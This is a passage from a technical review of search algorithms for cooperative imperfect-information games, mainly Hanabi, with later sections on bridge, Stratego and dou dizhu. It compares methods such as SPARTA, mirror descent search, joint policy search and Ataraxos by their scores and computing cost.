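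The blueprints averaged 23.66 for the first row and 23.67 for the others. Most of the standard errors are 0.03 or 0.04.

Fine-tuning clearly helped when both players searched. The team gained half a point, whereas search without fine-tuning barely improved on the blueprint. When only one player searched, the benefit was small and could be due to chance, which is unsurprising because her partner always follows the blueprint.

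But adding a second searcher did not improve the score. The most elaborate method in the table took 310 seconds a move and did no better than one player searching with a learned belief, which took one second. Hu and colleagues' original result for the seven-card game, 24.26, was higher than any of these. The runs used different trained networks, so I would not read much into a gap of a few hundredths, but these results show no sign of the advantage that joint planning had with two hints. Errors in the approximate belief may have cancelled it out, or 10,000 adjustments may have been too few to train good replies across so large a range. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A later method that lets both players search without public beliefs scored 24.28 in the same game, taking two seconds a move.

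### Which costs remain

The three methods cut different parts of the work of storing a range, updating it and choosing actions for it.

| Method | Storing | Updating | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Belief Search | A network replaces the list | Cheap, but valid only while the partner follows the blueprint | Avoided: one player chooses one action |
| RL search, both players | Still needs the exact list | One network run per hand, instead of one search | Training on samples replaces the comparison of prescriptions |
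| Belief fine-tuning | A network replaces the list | Retraining on every turn, valid for a changed policy | Left to the search method |

Belief fine-tuning and RL search together cover all three columns, but each turn requires training two networks. This is manageable when the program needs only the belief for the position it has reached. CAPI, the method that learned perfect codes in Trade Comm, needs far more beliefs because it scores 10,000 sets of prescriptions by looking at the belief that each possible result would leave. Retraining a network for each of those beliefs would take much too long, and Sokota, Hu and colleagues name this as a limit of their approach.

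RL search no longer compares *kⁿ* prescriptions, but its training still has to improve play across the whole range, and nearly all of that training goes into decision points the players are not at. As the range grows, each hand gets a smaller share of the samples, so the result depends more on how well the network generalises to hands it hasn't seen.

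## How can a player search only from the position she is in?

When both players use RL search, most of the computation goes to hands that neither player holds. A player who searches independently avoids this waste, but if her partner does too, they misread each other's moves.

Sokota, Farina and colleagues found a way for every player to search from her own position while limiting the damage from these misreadings. They treat each search as a small part of a learning algorithm that improves the whole team's policy.

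### Copying one round of learning

Some learning algorithms improve a policy in rounds. In each round, the algorithm estimates the value of every action at every decision point under the current policy, then adjusts all the probabilities at once. One more round might improve the team's blueprint, but Hanabi has far too many decision points to evaluate them all.

On her turn, though, Ana needs only the new policy's probabilities for her current decision point. If she can compute those without the rest of the policy, and Ben can do the same on his turn, the team will play exactly as if it had updated its entire policy before the game.

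Sokota, Farina and colleagues call a search *update-equivalent* to a learning algorithm if, for any blueprint and any decision point, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as the algorithm's next policy. Any guarantee about one round of the algorithm then also applies to the search.

This works only for algorithms whose latest policy is good on its own. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, guarantees only that its average strategy over all rounds is good, so copying a single round could produce poor play. The algorithm must also use only information that Ana can get from her own position. Many algorithms need just the blueprint's probabilities at her decision point and the value of each action there. She estimates the values with rollouts from her private belief, assuming that everyone has followed the blueprint so far and will follow it after her move.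 She then applies the algorithm's update rule to the blueprint's probabilities and these estimates.

As the number of rollouts grows, the result approaches the algorithm's next policy, provided a tiny change in the values can't greatly change the update rule's output.

Ana computes her belief as if Ben had followed the blueprint, although he has been searching too. This is the right belief to use because the learning algorithm evaluates actions under the current policy, which is the blueprint. It therefore needs no correction of the kind that SPARTA's replays and belief fine-tuning provide. Neither player has to reconstruct the other's search or fill in a prescription for the rest of the range, and the number of rollouts doesn't depend on the size of the range.

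### When both players pick the best-looking action

The simplest update rule gives all the probability to the action with the highest value. Applying this rule in every round is called policy iteration, and Tesauro and Galperin pointed out in 1996 that choosing the best action by rollouts amounts to one round of it. A single decision-maker who repeats these rounds reaches an optimal policy, but a team may get worse in the first round.

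Suppose Ana and Ben each choose X or Y without seeing the other's choice, and the team scores 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Under the blueprint, each plays X with probability 0.6. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48.

Ana learns from her rollouts that playing X is worth 0.4 (the chance that Ben plays Y) and playing Y is worth 0.6. If she alone switched to Y, the expected score would rise from 0.48 to 0.6. But Ben is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so they both play Y and score 0, even though each evaluated the blueprint correctly.

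### Mirror descent search

Sokota, Farina and colleagues avoid this by using *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that penalises large changes. At each decision point, the new probabilities maximise

expected value − (1/η) × KL(new policy, blueprint)

where η is the step size. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum over actions of new(*a*) × log(new(*a*)/blueprint(*a*)), which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. A small step size makes the penalty heavy and keeps the new policy close to the blueprint.

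The solution has a simple form. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the quantity value(*a*) − (1/η) × log(new(*a*)/blueprint(*a*)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

new probability of *a* ∝ blueprint probability of *a* × exp(η × value of *a*)

and the player then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Mirror descent search* estimates the values by rollouts and then applies this update rule.

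Suppose Ana is choosing among three actions in Hanabi, and the step size is 20. Adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change the result after rescaling, so the table gives each action's multiplier relative to that of playing the card.

| Action | Blueprint | Estimated final score | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a card | 70% | 24.00 | 1 | 40% |
| Give a hint | 25% | 24.05 | 2.7 | 39% |
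| Discard | 5% | 24.10 | 7.4 | 21% |

A player who chose the action with the highest average score would discard. SPARTA would also discard, because discarding beats the blueprint's choice by more than SPARTA's threshold of 0.05 points. Mirror descent search makes discarding four times as likely as before, but playing the card remains the most likely action.

In the game with X and Y, a step size of 1 gives X a weight of 0.6 × exp(0.4), or 0.895, and Y a weight of 0.4 × exp(0.6), or 0.729. After rescaling, each player chooses X with probability 0.551, and the expected score rises from 0.48 to 0.495. With a step size of 10, the players overshoot. The probability of X falls to 0.169, and the score drops to 0.28 because both usually choose Y.

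### Why a small enough step helps

Sokota, Farina and colleagues prove that, in a common-payoff game, running mirror descent at every decision point with a small enough step size never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever the update changes the policy. The result requires the blueprint to give every action a positive probability at every decision point.

The game with X and Y shows why. If either player alone lowers her probability of X by Δ, the score rises by 0.2Δ. If both do, these gains add up to 0.4Δ, but the two changes also interfere with each other, which lowers the score by 2Δ².

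| Step size | New probability of X | Separate gains, added up | Loss from changing together | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.372 | 0.281 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.240 | 0.720 | 0 |

When Δ is small, Δ² is much smaller, so the gains outweigh the loss. In this game, they outweigh it for any step size below about 4.05.

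The general proof uses the same idea. A team's expected score is a polynomial in its action probabilities, so its slope changes smoothly as the policy changes. The mirror descent update always points uphill, and its length shrinks with the step size. If the step is short enough, the slope stays positive along the whole path from the old policy to the new one, so the new policy must have a higher expected score.

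For the same reason, an outdated belief does little harm after a small step. If Ben's search has barely changed his action probabilities, Ana's inferences from his moves are still nearly right. But if a large step changes what his moves mean, her rollouts will start from the wrong hands.

The condition on positive probabilities matters for two reasons. If the blueprint never takes some action, the decision points after it are never reached, and the values there are undefined. The update also multiplies the existing probabilities, so it can't raise the probability of an action that starts at zero. The last layer of a neural network policy usually gives every legal action at least a tiny probability, which satisfies the condition.

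The theorem does not specify how small the step must be, which depends on the game, the blueprint and the units of the score. If the team scored 100 points for differing choices instead of 1, the limit of 4.05 would become 0.0405.

### What small steps can miss

Suppose the blueprint has Ana and Ben each play X half the time, which scores 0.5 on average. Both actions are then worth 0.5 to each player, so the update multiplies the probabilities of X and Y by the same number. Rescaling undoes this, and the policy stays the same whatever the step size. Yet the players could score 1 every time by agreeing that Ana plays X and Ben plays Y.

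This is a joint deviation, since neither player gains by changing alone. The theorem allows the update to miss it because leaving the policy unchanged doesn't lower the score. The 50-50 policy is not a local optimum, although Sokota, Farina and colleagues describe a policy that the update leaves unchanged as one. If Ana's probability of X rises by a small amount δ and Ben's falls by δ, the score rises by 2δ², even though the slope at 50-50 is zero in every direction.

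Search gets stuck in the same way in the red-and-blue game if Ana moves at random and Ben guesses at random. Mirror descent search can change both players' policies on the same turn or over many turns, but it chooses each change based on what that change alone would gain. It therefore needs a blueprint that already contains a reasonable code.

A slight difference between the players would be enough for the updates to start changing how they play. If Ana played X with probability 0.51 and Ben with 0.49, the update would push Ana towards X and Ben towards Y, and many rounds would bring the score close to 1. A search copies only one round, so it would change these probabilities only slightly.

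### From the theorem to a Hanabi program

To play Hanabi, Sokota, Farina and colleagues took the version of single-agent SPARTA with a learned belief and made three changes. All players search, they use the mirror descent update instead of choosing the action with the highest average, and they use the result without first checking that it beats the blueprint. The program departs from the theorem's conditions in several ways.

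**Learned beliefs.** The theorem assumes that Ana samples from her exact private belief under the blueprint, but the program samples from a neural network that approximates it. The network's training doesn't account for search, and this method doesn't need it to. However, the network may be less accurate in positions that the blueprint rarely reaches, and search makes such positions more common. Ataraxos has the same problem in Stratego, where human opponents play very differently from its own networks. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues therefore switch off random parts of its belief network during training, a standard technique that helps a network handle unfamiliar inputs.

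Ataraxos uses 10,000 rollouts per move in Hanabi, divided evenly among the legal actions, so with 20 actions each gets 500. Its two-player scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points from game to game, so each action's average score would have a sampling error of about 0.036 points. At the program's step size of 30, that error multiplies or divides an action's weight by nearly three. Ataraxos reduces this problem by testing every action on the same sampled hands, so a lucky deal tends to raise all the averages together.

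In theory, a player draws her action at random from the updated probabilities, but in Sokota, Farina and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, she takes the most likely action. In the game with X and Y, a step size of 1 leaves X as the more likely action for both players, so under this rule they would both play X and score 0. This is less of a risk in Hanabi because players take turns and see each other's moves, but the theorem no longer covers what the team does.

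Taking the likeliest action also turns the update into a kind of threshold. An action replaces the blueprint's favourite only if its value is higher by more than

log(favourite's blueprint probability ÷ this action's blueprint probability) ÷ η

With a step size of 20, an action with a tenth of the favourite's probability has to look 0.12 points better, and one with a hundredth has to look 0.23 points better. SPARTA uses the same threshold for every action, while here the threshold is higher for moves that would surprise a partner more, which he is also more likely to misread. This may be why the program doesn't need the separate check.

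Sokota, Farina and colleagues use a step size of 20, found by trial, for both of their Hanabi variants. With this step size, a difference of 0.1 points between two actions changes their relative odds by the same factor as a step size of 10 did in the game with X and Y, where the score fell. The theorem does not show that 20 is small enough. The evidence comes from seven-card Hanabi, where they tried a range of step sizes. As the step size grew, performance rose to a peak and then declined, and could fall below that of the blueprint.

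Ataraxos's settings vary widely between games. Its step size is 30 in Hanabi, 10 in Barrage Stratego (a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side) and 5 in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the games use different scoring scales, so the method will probably need tuning again for each new game.

In Stratego, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues tested the penalty for moving away from the blueprint. Without search, Ataraxos's policy network had a rating of 2,095 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Search with the penalty raised the rating to 2,218, but search without it lowered the rating to 1,733. The researchers attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. Teammates have a slightly different problem, but in both cases the rollouts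 simulate a player who doesn't act exactly like the real one.

The Stratego version adds a second penalty, for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Between opponents, ordinary mirror descent can cycle, as when each player in rock-paper-scissors keeps adapting to the other's last change. The second penalty dampens these cycles. Sokota, Farina and colleagues call this method magnetic mirror descent search.

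### Why the search stops after one step

If one round of mirror descent improves the policy, a second should improve it further, but the second is much harder to copy because its values would have to come from the updated policy instead of the blueprint. Each rollout would then need a new search at every later turn to find out what the players would do. With 40 turns left, 10,000 rollouts would pass through 400,000 decision points, and searching each point with 10,000 rollouts would take 4 billion rollouts for one move. The player would also need a belief based on the updated policy, so she would again face the problem of interpreting a partner's searches.

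Extra computing time therefore has limited value. More rollouts make the estimates more accurate, but even perfect estimates produce only one round of improvement. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues call this a limitation of Ataraxos and suggest that a more sophisticated search could keep improving with more computation.

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) take more than one step in games between two opponents. They continue to train the policy network during play, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. In the board game Battleship, this method won over 80% of games against an opponent that didn't reason further during play.

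Kubicek and colleagues also bound how far such training can move a policy, even if it runs to convergence. The distance is at most the reference policy's exploitability, ε, divided by the weight of the penalty. Exploitability measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against a policy, so training can't move a policy far if it is already hard to exploit. But the bound covers training on the game as a whole, and they acknowledge that both their approach and single-step search can increase exploitability in the worst case. Exploitability also has no direct counterpart in a team, so we can't tell from their result how many steps teammates could safely take.

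### Splitting a joint change between decision points

Mirror descent search has no way to test whether two changes would work well together. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, search for such combinations directly. Their method depends on an exact formula for the effect of changing a policy at several decision points:

change in score = Σ (chance of reaching *h* under the new policy) × (gain at *h*)

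The sum includes only the histories *h* at which the policy changes. The gain at *h* is how much better the new choice is than the old one if everyone follows the old policy afterwards.

In the red-and-blue game, suppose that under the blueprint Ana always plays left and Ben always guesses red, which scores 0.5. Under the proposed change, Ana plays right when she sees blue, and Ben guesses blue after she plays right.

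- **Ana's change** applies half the time. Its gain is 0, because Ben would still have guessed red under the old policy.
- **Ben's change** applies after right. Under the new policy, he reaches this point only when the colour is blue, which happens half the time. His new guess then gains 1 point.

The total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the score rises from 0.5 to 1. Ana never plays right under the old policy, so weighting histories by that policy would have given Ben's new reply no value. The formula gives the reply its correct value because it weights each history by how often the *new* policy reaches it.

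Joint policy search uses this formula to test chains of changes. It tries a new action at one player's decision point, then a new action for whoever acts next at a decision point that could follow, and so on. It adopts the chain with the highest total if that total is positive, and otherwise keeps the current policy. This is why Tian and colleagues can guarantee that the score never falls, however large the change.

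Before searching, the program must visit every state of the game once to compute how often the old policy reaches it and what it is worth. After that, testing a proposal takes little extra work. In games small enough to allow a comparison, this was 3 to 30 times as fast as re-evaluating the whole game for each proposal.

In one of the small games, the first player sees a secret number and sends binary signals one at a time, then the second player guesses the number. Joint policy search started from policies that averaged 0.85 with five, six or seven signals, and it reached the perfect score of 1 each time. In a miniature version of bridge, it raised the average from 2.60 to 2.74, while the best known solution scores 2.89. The search tests only a limited set of chains, so it can still get stuck.

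Evaluating only a sample of histories at each decision point, instead of all of them, sometimes helped the program escape. The program lost its guarantee, and its score could collapse from one iteration to the next. But the best policy it found during the run was often as good as the one from the full calculation, and in a toy version of Hanabi it was better.

### Joint changes in bridge

Tian and colleagues also applied a sampled version to bridge, which is too large for the full calculation. Four people play in two partnerships and bid for a contract before playing any cards. Partners can't see each other's hands, so they use their bids to describe what they hold. Each player could be dealt any of 635 billion hands.

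Here the search took place during training. In a small fraction of training games, the program stopped at a position and tried combinations of new bids for a player and her partner, while their opponents kept to their current policy. The best sequences became training examples for the bidding network. Tian and colleagues compared the resulting network with ten others that they had trained separately. They measured the difference in international match points (IMPs), which compare how two teams do with the same cards.

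| Further training | Share of games searched | IMPs per deal against ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Search over one player's bids | 1% | 0.37 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 1% | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 5% | 0.66 ± 0.11 |
| Joint policy search | 10% | 0.39 ± 0.11 |

The best result came from changing both partners' bids together, but that version used five times as much search as the single-player version, so the extra search may explain some of the gain. When both versions searched on 1% of games, they differed by 0.10 IMPs, which is within the stated margins. Searching on more than 5% of games made the network worse, which Tian and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

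After 14 days of training, the program beat WBridge5, a winner of several computer bridge championships, by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 games, with a standard error of 0.22. For comparison, a top professional team is about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than a team of advanced amateurs. The match tested only the bidding. Tian and colleagues scored each contract by computing the best possible play with all four hands visible, rather than by playing out the cards. They acknowledge that this put WBridge5 at a disadvantage, because its designers built it for real card play and human bidding conventions.

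The guarantee doesn't apply to the bridge program, because the program relies on samples and faces opponents. The bridge results show that joint changes can help train a large network, but they don't test joint policy search as a way to choose moves during play.

### Staying close to human play

A penalty for leaving the blueprint can also help a program play well while still playing like a human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with networks trained to imitate human players, which predict human moves well but play worse than the experts they imitate. Searching without restraint makes such a network stronger but less human-like. The paper therefore subtracts from each policy's value a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the imitation network. The penalty's weight, λ, is the inverse of the step size.

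For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues added the penalty to SPARTA, and the combination produces the same update as mirror descent search. The resulting program scored much higher than the imitation network and predicted human moves at least as well. According to Sokota, Farina and colleagues, the method reliably improved weak policies, though Jacob and colleagues didn't recognise that the update came with a guarantee.

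The improvement in prediction is surprising because the network was trained only to predict human moves. Jacob and colleagues found the same effect in chess and Go with tree search, which implicitly applies a similar penalty. A network trained on chess players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding a moderate amount of search raised this to 54.3%, but search with the weakest penalty lowered it to 52.4%. A plausible explanation is that good players also look ahead, so a little search corrects mistakes that the network makes but they don't.

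On a team that includes a person, the penalty keeps the program's beliefs close to valid and its moves within conventions that the person knows. If the program learned its blueprint by playing with itself, the penalty gives only the first benefit, because staying close to private conventions doesn't make them easier for a new partner to understand.

### Limited knowledge between opponents

Players in adversarial games can also search without listing every publicly possible position. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) have the searching player ignore any position that she knows her opponent knows she has ruled out. She fixes her own strategy at decision points she could not be at and solves the smaller game that remains. As in the game with X and Y, this can go wrong when separate searches all make the same correction. In their counterexample, a player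 privately sees a number from 1 to *N*, then both players choose heads or tails, and her opponent wins if the choices match. Her blueprint plays heads slightly too often whatever the number. For each number, she searches as if she will still play heads too often for all the others, so she switches to tails to compensate. She ends up always playing tails, which her opponent can exploit. Zhang and Sandholm prove that permanently adding each solution to the blueprint for use in later games avoids this problem. In their experiments, the method reduced exploitability in practical games even without that safeguard. Their later program, Obscuro, also lets the player's strategy change at decision points she could not be at. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. The number of positions consistent with common knowledge can reach 10¹⁸, but Obscuro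 starts each search from a sample of at most a few hundred. It beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4.

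## Which approach does better as hidden information grows?

Researchers have directly compared public-belief search with search from a player's own position in only two games, both forms of two-player Hanabi. In the standard game, the two approaches scored the same, but searching from the player's own position took about a hundredth of the time. In the game with more hidden information, searching from the player's own position also scored a tenth of a point higher. Researchers haven't made this comparison in larger games because public-belief search takes too much computation there. Search from a player's own position still helps in those games, though the evidence comes mainly from the program Ataraxos.

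### Seconds against minutes

Sokota, Farina and colleagues presented the comparison in 2024. The older methods started from a blueprint that averaged 24.23 points. Mirror descent search started from a different network, which the researchers picked because it was about as strong, at 24.24. These are the results for the standard game, with standard errors:

| Method | Who searches | Belief | Time per move | Average score |
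|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | One player | Exact | 3 seconds | 24.57 ± 0.03 |
| RL search | One player | Exact | 35 seconds | 24.59 ± 0.02 |
| SPARTA | Both players | Exact | 450 seconds | 24.61 ± 0.02 |
| RL search | Both players | Exact | 180 seconds | 24.62 ± 0.03 |
| SPARTA | One player | Learned | 1 second | 24.52 ± 0.02 |
| Mirror descent search | Both players | Learned | 2 seconds | 24.62 ± 0.02 |

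Mirror descent search matched the two slowest methods, even though it sampled hands from a neural network and they used the exact list. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* that a game of Hanabi can't last more than 89 turns. An 89-turn game would take about three minutes at 2 seconds a move, four and a half hours at 180 seconds, and eleven hours at 450 seconds.

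The speed advantage is real, but comparison with the slow methods exaggerates it. SPARTA took 450 seconds partly because Fickinger and colleagues set its cap on the range so that a game would take roughly as long as with RL search. A lower cap would have made it faster. With one player searching and an exact belief, SPARTA needed only 3 seconds to reach 24.57, which is 0.05 below mirror descent search and within the margin of error. In the standard game, then, the slow methods' extra time improved the score very little.

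The fifth row is the most useful for judging the new method because it uses the same blueprint and belief network as mirror descent search. The method in that row scored 0.10 points less, about three and a half standard errors. In Learned Belief Search, adding a second independent searcher had lowered the score, but with the mirror descent update, two searchers scored higher than one.

However, nobody tested the changes between that row and mirror descent search separately, so the second searcher, the new update and the missing check against the blueprint could each have contributed. Sokota, Farina and colleagues call the missing check a handicap in one place and an advantage in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the check protects a player from bad changes but takes time and usually sends her back to the blueprint.

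### Does the gap widen?

In the seven-card game with four hint tokens, mirror descent search averaged 24.28 ± 0.02 at 2 seconds a move. RL search by both players, with fine-tuned beliefs, averaged 24.18 ± 0.03 at 310 seconds a move. The difference of 0.10 is nearly three times its standard error. Sokota, Farina and colleagues conclude that the gap between their method and public-belief search widens as private information increases.

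Two games are weak evidence of a trend. The gap grew from 0.00 to 0.10 points, and the standard error of that growth is about 0.05. The seven-card game also has half as many hint tokens, so the games differ in more than the number of hidden cards.

Part of the growth in the gap comes from a change in how RL search got its beliefs. It used the exact list of hands in the five-card game and an approximation in the seven-card game. In the earlier experiments on belief fine-tuning, RL search with the approximate belief scored 24.58 in the five-card game. With that score as the starting point, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.10, which is not much more than its standard error. However, the seven-card game forced RL search to approximate, so one could fairly count the resulting errors as an effect of hidden information.

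Scores in the two games aren't directly comparable, because the seven-card blueprints leave more room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the points its blueprint was losing gives a fairer picture:

| Method | Five cards, eight hints | Seven cards, four hints |
|---|---|---|
| RL search, both players | 51% | 38% |
| SPARTA with a learned belief, one player | 37% | 38% |
| Mirror descent search, both players | 50% | 46% |

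Each percentage is uncertain by roughly three to seven points. RL search by both players recovered a smaller share in the game with more hidden information, as the theory predicts. Both methods that search from a player's own position held up better. But mirror descent search's lead over the single searcher with the same networks hardly changed (0.10 points with five cards and 0.11 with seven), so the evidence for a widening gap comes from public-belief search doing worse rather than mirror descent search doing better.

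An older result makes the seven-card lead look less secure. In 2021, Hu and colleagues reported that Learned Belief Search with one player searching scored 24.26 ± 0.01 in this game, level with mirror descent search. In the 2024 comparison, one searcher with a learned belief scored 24.17, although the two blueprints were equally strong. Two versions of nearly the same method therefore differed by 0.09 points, almost as much as the lead itself. Some of this difference may come from Hu and colleagues ending each rollout after 16 moves, which in the five-card game scored 0.06 points more than playing every rollout to the end. The rest probably comes from the networks, since search can improve some blueprints more than others with the same average score.

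Sokota, Farina and colleagues also didn't test mirror descent search in the two-hint game, where public-belief search had its clearest success, apparently because the partners could change their code together. Mirror descent search improves each decision separately, so it should be weakest there.

In the seven-card game, mirror descent search did best at an intermediate step size of 20. Choosing the best of several settings by their noisy scores in a game, then reporting the winning score from that same game, overstates performance. The standard error of 0.02 suggests that this effect is small, and the same step size also worked in the five-card game.

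There is no public-belief score to compare with in games with virtually no public information. Sokota, Farina and colleagues tried two such games, phantom tic-tac-toe and a small version of Dark Hex, a board game in which the players can't see each other's stones. Both games are competitive, so they used the adversarial form of their search. The blueprint moved at random, and the belief consisted of ten sampled histories. They trained an opponent to beat the resulting policy and scored the opponent from 0 to 100. Search lowered the opponent's score from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in phantom tic-tac-toe. A policy trained for a million steps, without search, did better, holding the opponent to 34 and 37. Search therefore helped even with a crude belief, but not enough to make up for an untrained blueprint.

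### More players, more searchers

Seven-card hands increase private information, and so does adding players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues did the latter with Ataraxos, which they first described in November 2025 and revised in 2026. Its search uses the same kind of update as mirror descent search.

With four or five players, each holds four cards instead of five. A searching player sees every hand but her own, so she has only those four cards to guess. A planner that works from public information has to consider every combination of hands the searching player might see, and each extra player increases the number of combinations.

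| Players | Hands the searcher might hold, at most | Decision points in her range, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Three | 9.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| Four | 390,625 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five | 390,625 | 2.3 × 10²² |

From the searcher's position, the five-player game has fewer possibilities than the two-player game, but its public range is more than a thousand trillion times as large. This is why Lerer and colleagues let only one player search in teams of three or more.

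Ataraxos lets any number of players search. The table gives its average score over 10,000 games, with the share of perfect games in brackets. The standard errors of the scores range from 0.005 to 0.012.

| Players searching | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.454 (69.6%) | 24.612 (77.6%) | 24.466 (68.5%) | 23.485 (26.8%) |
| One | 24.614 (75.7%) | 24.780 (84.8%) | 24.683 (77.7%) | 24.008 (39.2%) |
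| Two | 24.654 (77.5%) | 24.837 (87.8%) | 24.776 (83.5%) | 24.213 (47.4%) |
| Three | | 24.863 (89.9%) | 24.821 (86.1%) | 24.340 (53.9%) |
| Four | | | 24.852 (88.4%) | 24.393 (56.8%) |
| Five | | | | 24.410 (58.1%) |

Every additional searcher raised the average, by more than three and a half standard errors in every case except the fifth searcher's, where the increase could be chance. This is the strongest evidence so far that teammates can search independently without misreading one another, because it covers four team sizes and uses five times as many games as the 2024 comparison.

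The gains shrink as more players search. In the five-player game, the first searcher added 0.52 points and the next four added 0.21, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02. One possible reason is that the first searchers correct most of the mistakes that any searcher would find. Another is that each new searcher makes everyone's beliefs a little less accurate, since those beliefs assume that all players follow the blueprint. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

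With one player searching, Ataraxos recovered a smaller share of the points its blueprint was losing than the single searcher in Lerer and colleagues' experiments, who had an exact belief. Ataraxos recovered between 29% and 43%, depending on team size, compared with between 45% and 61% for Lerer and colleagues' searcher. This isn't a clean comparison, because Lerer and colleagues' blueprint was weaker and may have made more mistakes that were easy to correct. Ataraxos pulls ahead in larger teams because every player can search. With all players searching, it recovered 65% of the lost points with three players, 72% with four and 61% with five, but only 37% with two.

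### Who holds the record?

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues write that Ataraxos set a new state of the art in Hanabi "with statistical significance for all variants". They compare it with RL search for two players and, for larger teams, with the learned policies from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), which play without search. The last column below adds a baseline they left out, a hand-written program with one player searching.

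| Players | Ataraxos, all searching | Score it was compared with | Hat-coding program with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24.654 ± 0.007 | 24.62 ± 0.03 | 22.78 ± 0.02 |
| Three | 24.863 ± 0.005 | 24.76 ± 0.02 | 24.83 ± 0.006 |
| Four | 24.852 ± 0.005 | 24.59 ± 0.04 | 24.96 ± 0.003 |
| Five | 24.410 ± 0.009 | 24.09 ± 0.06 | 24.94 ± 0.004 |

For two players, the claim doesn't hold. The lead over RL search is 0.034 points, and its standard error is 0.031. There was also a higher score to beat, the 24.66 ± 0.01 that Hu and colleagues had reported for SPARTA in 2021. Ataraxos is only level with that result. (The list of records that Grooten and colleagues compiled in 2022 also gives 24.62 for two players, so Ataraxos's designers weren't the first to miss it.)

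Ataraxos needed a hundredth of the computation of the previous best program if that program is RL search by both players, but the older result also weakens this claim. SPARTA took only 364 seconds a game to score 24.66, because just one player searched. Learned Belief Search, with the same blueprint, scored 24.62 in 69 seconds a game. Mirror descent search runs as many rollouts per move as Ataraxos and would take about two minutes for a game of 60 turns.

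The blueprints behind the two best scores were almost equally strong. SPARTA's single searcher added 0.24 points to a blueprint that averaged 24.42, while Ataraxos's two searchers added 0.20 to one that averaged 24.454. As long as a program can list every possible hand, one searcher with an exact belief still does at least as well as the newer approach.

With four and five players, the highest scores come from a different kind of program, which uses *hat-coding*. The name comes from puzzles in which people work out the colour of their own hat from what others announce. Lerer and colleagues ran their search on one such program, WTFWThat.

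In a simple version for five players, the team numbers eight instructions from 0 to 7: play or discard your first, second, third or fourth card. Everyone agrees on a rule that assigns an instruction to any hand. The team also numbers the eight kinds of hint, since a player can name either a colour or a rank to any of four teammates.

Suppose it is Ana's turn, and the rule assigns 3 to Ben's hand, 7 to Cara's, 2 to Dan's and 5 to Eve's. These add up to 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so Ana gives hint number 1. Ben can see the other three hands, so he knows that they contribute 7 + 2 + 5 = 14. Only 3 can be added to 14 to leave a remainder of 1 after division by 8, so his instruction is 3. Cara, Dan and Eve work out their own instructions the same way, so all four players learn what to do from one hint.

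The trick depends on having several listeners who can each see what the others hold. With two players there is only one listener, and WTFWThat averages 19.45 without search. With five players it averages 24.89 without search. When one of the five searches, the average is 24.94 and 95.5% of games are perfect. Ataraxos gets a perfect score in 58.1% of five-player games.

Lerer and colleagues note that players consider such codes "somewhat against the spirit of the game", because the literal content of a hint no longer matters. Researchers therefore usually list them separately. Among programs that learn their own code through self-play, Ataraxos has the best published scores for three, four and five players, by margins of about five standard errors or more. With three players, it also outscores the hat-coding program.

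Learned codes can be as private as hat-coding, though. Forkel and colleagues trained several five-player teams separately. The teams averaged 24.09 when each played with its own copies, but 0.32 when players from different teams played together. The researchers then trained new teams with a larger bonus for keeping their choices random, which discourages arbitrary codes. After training, the networks always took their most likely action. The new teams averaged 23.59 with one another and 23.73 with their own copies, about a third of a point less than the first teams scored with theirs. The record tables count only games between copies, which favors private codes.

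Forkel and colleagues' best policies also outscore Ataraxos's blueprints at every team size when neither uses search. With five players, their policies score 24.09, which is higher than Ataraxos's score with one player searching. Their networks took more than 100 hours to train for a five-player team, compared with two days for Ataraxos's policy. Running the Ataraxos search on these stronger policies would probably raise the record, but no one has published a test of this.

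In the five-player game, a good hat-code without any search scores almost half a point higher than a learned code with all five players searching. No player could move the team from the learned code to the hat-code by changing only her own moves, because a hat-code is useless unless everyone follows it. A search that improves one decision at a time makes better use of the code in the blueprint, but it can't replace that code with a much better one.

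### Two peasants and a landlord

Hanabi is an unusual game, so it matters whether teammates can also search independently in other games. In *dou dizhu*, two peasants play against a landlord, who starts with more cards. Players hide their hands, and a side wins when one of its players has played all their cards. The peasants can coordinate only through the cards they play. The game has more than 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals.

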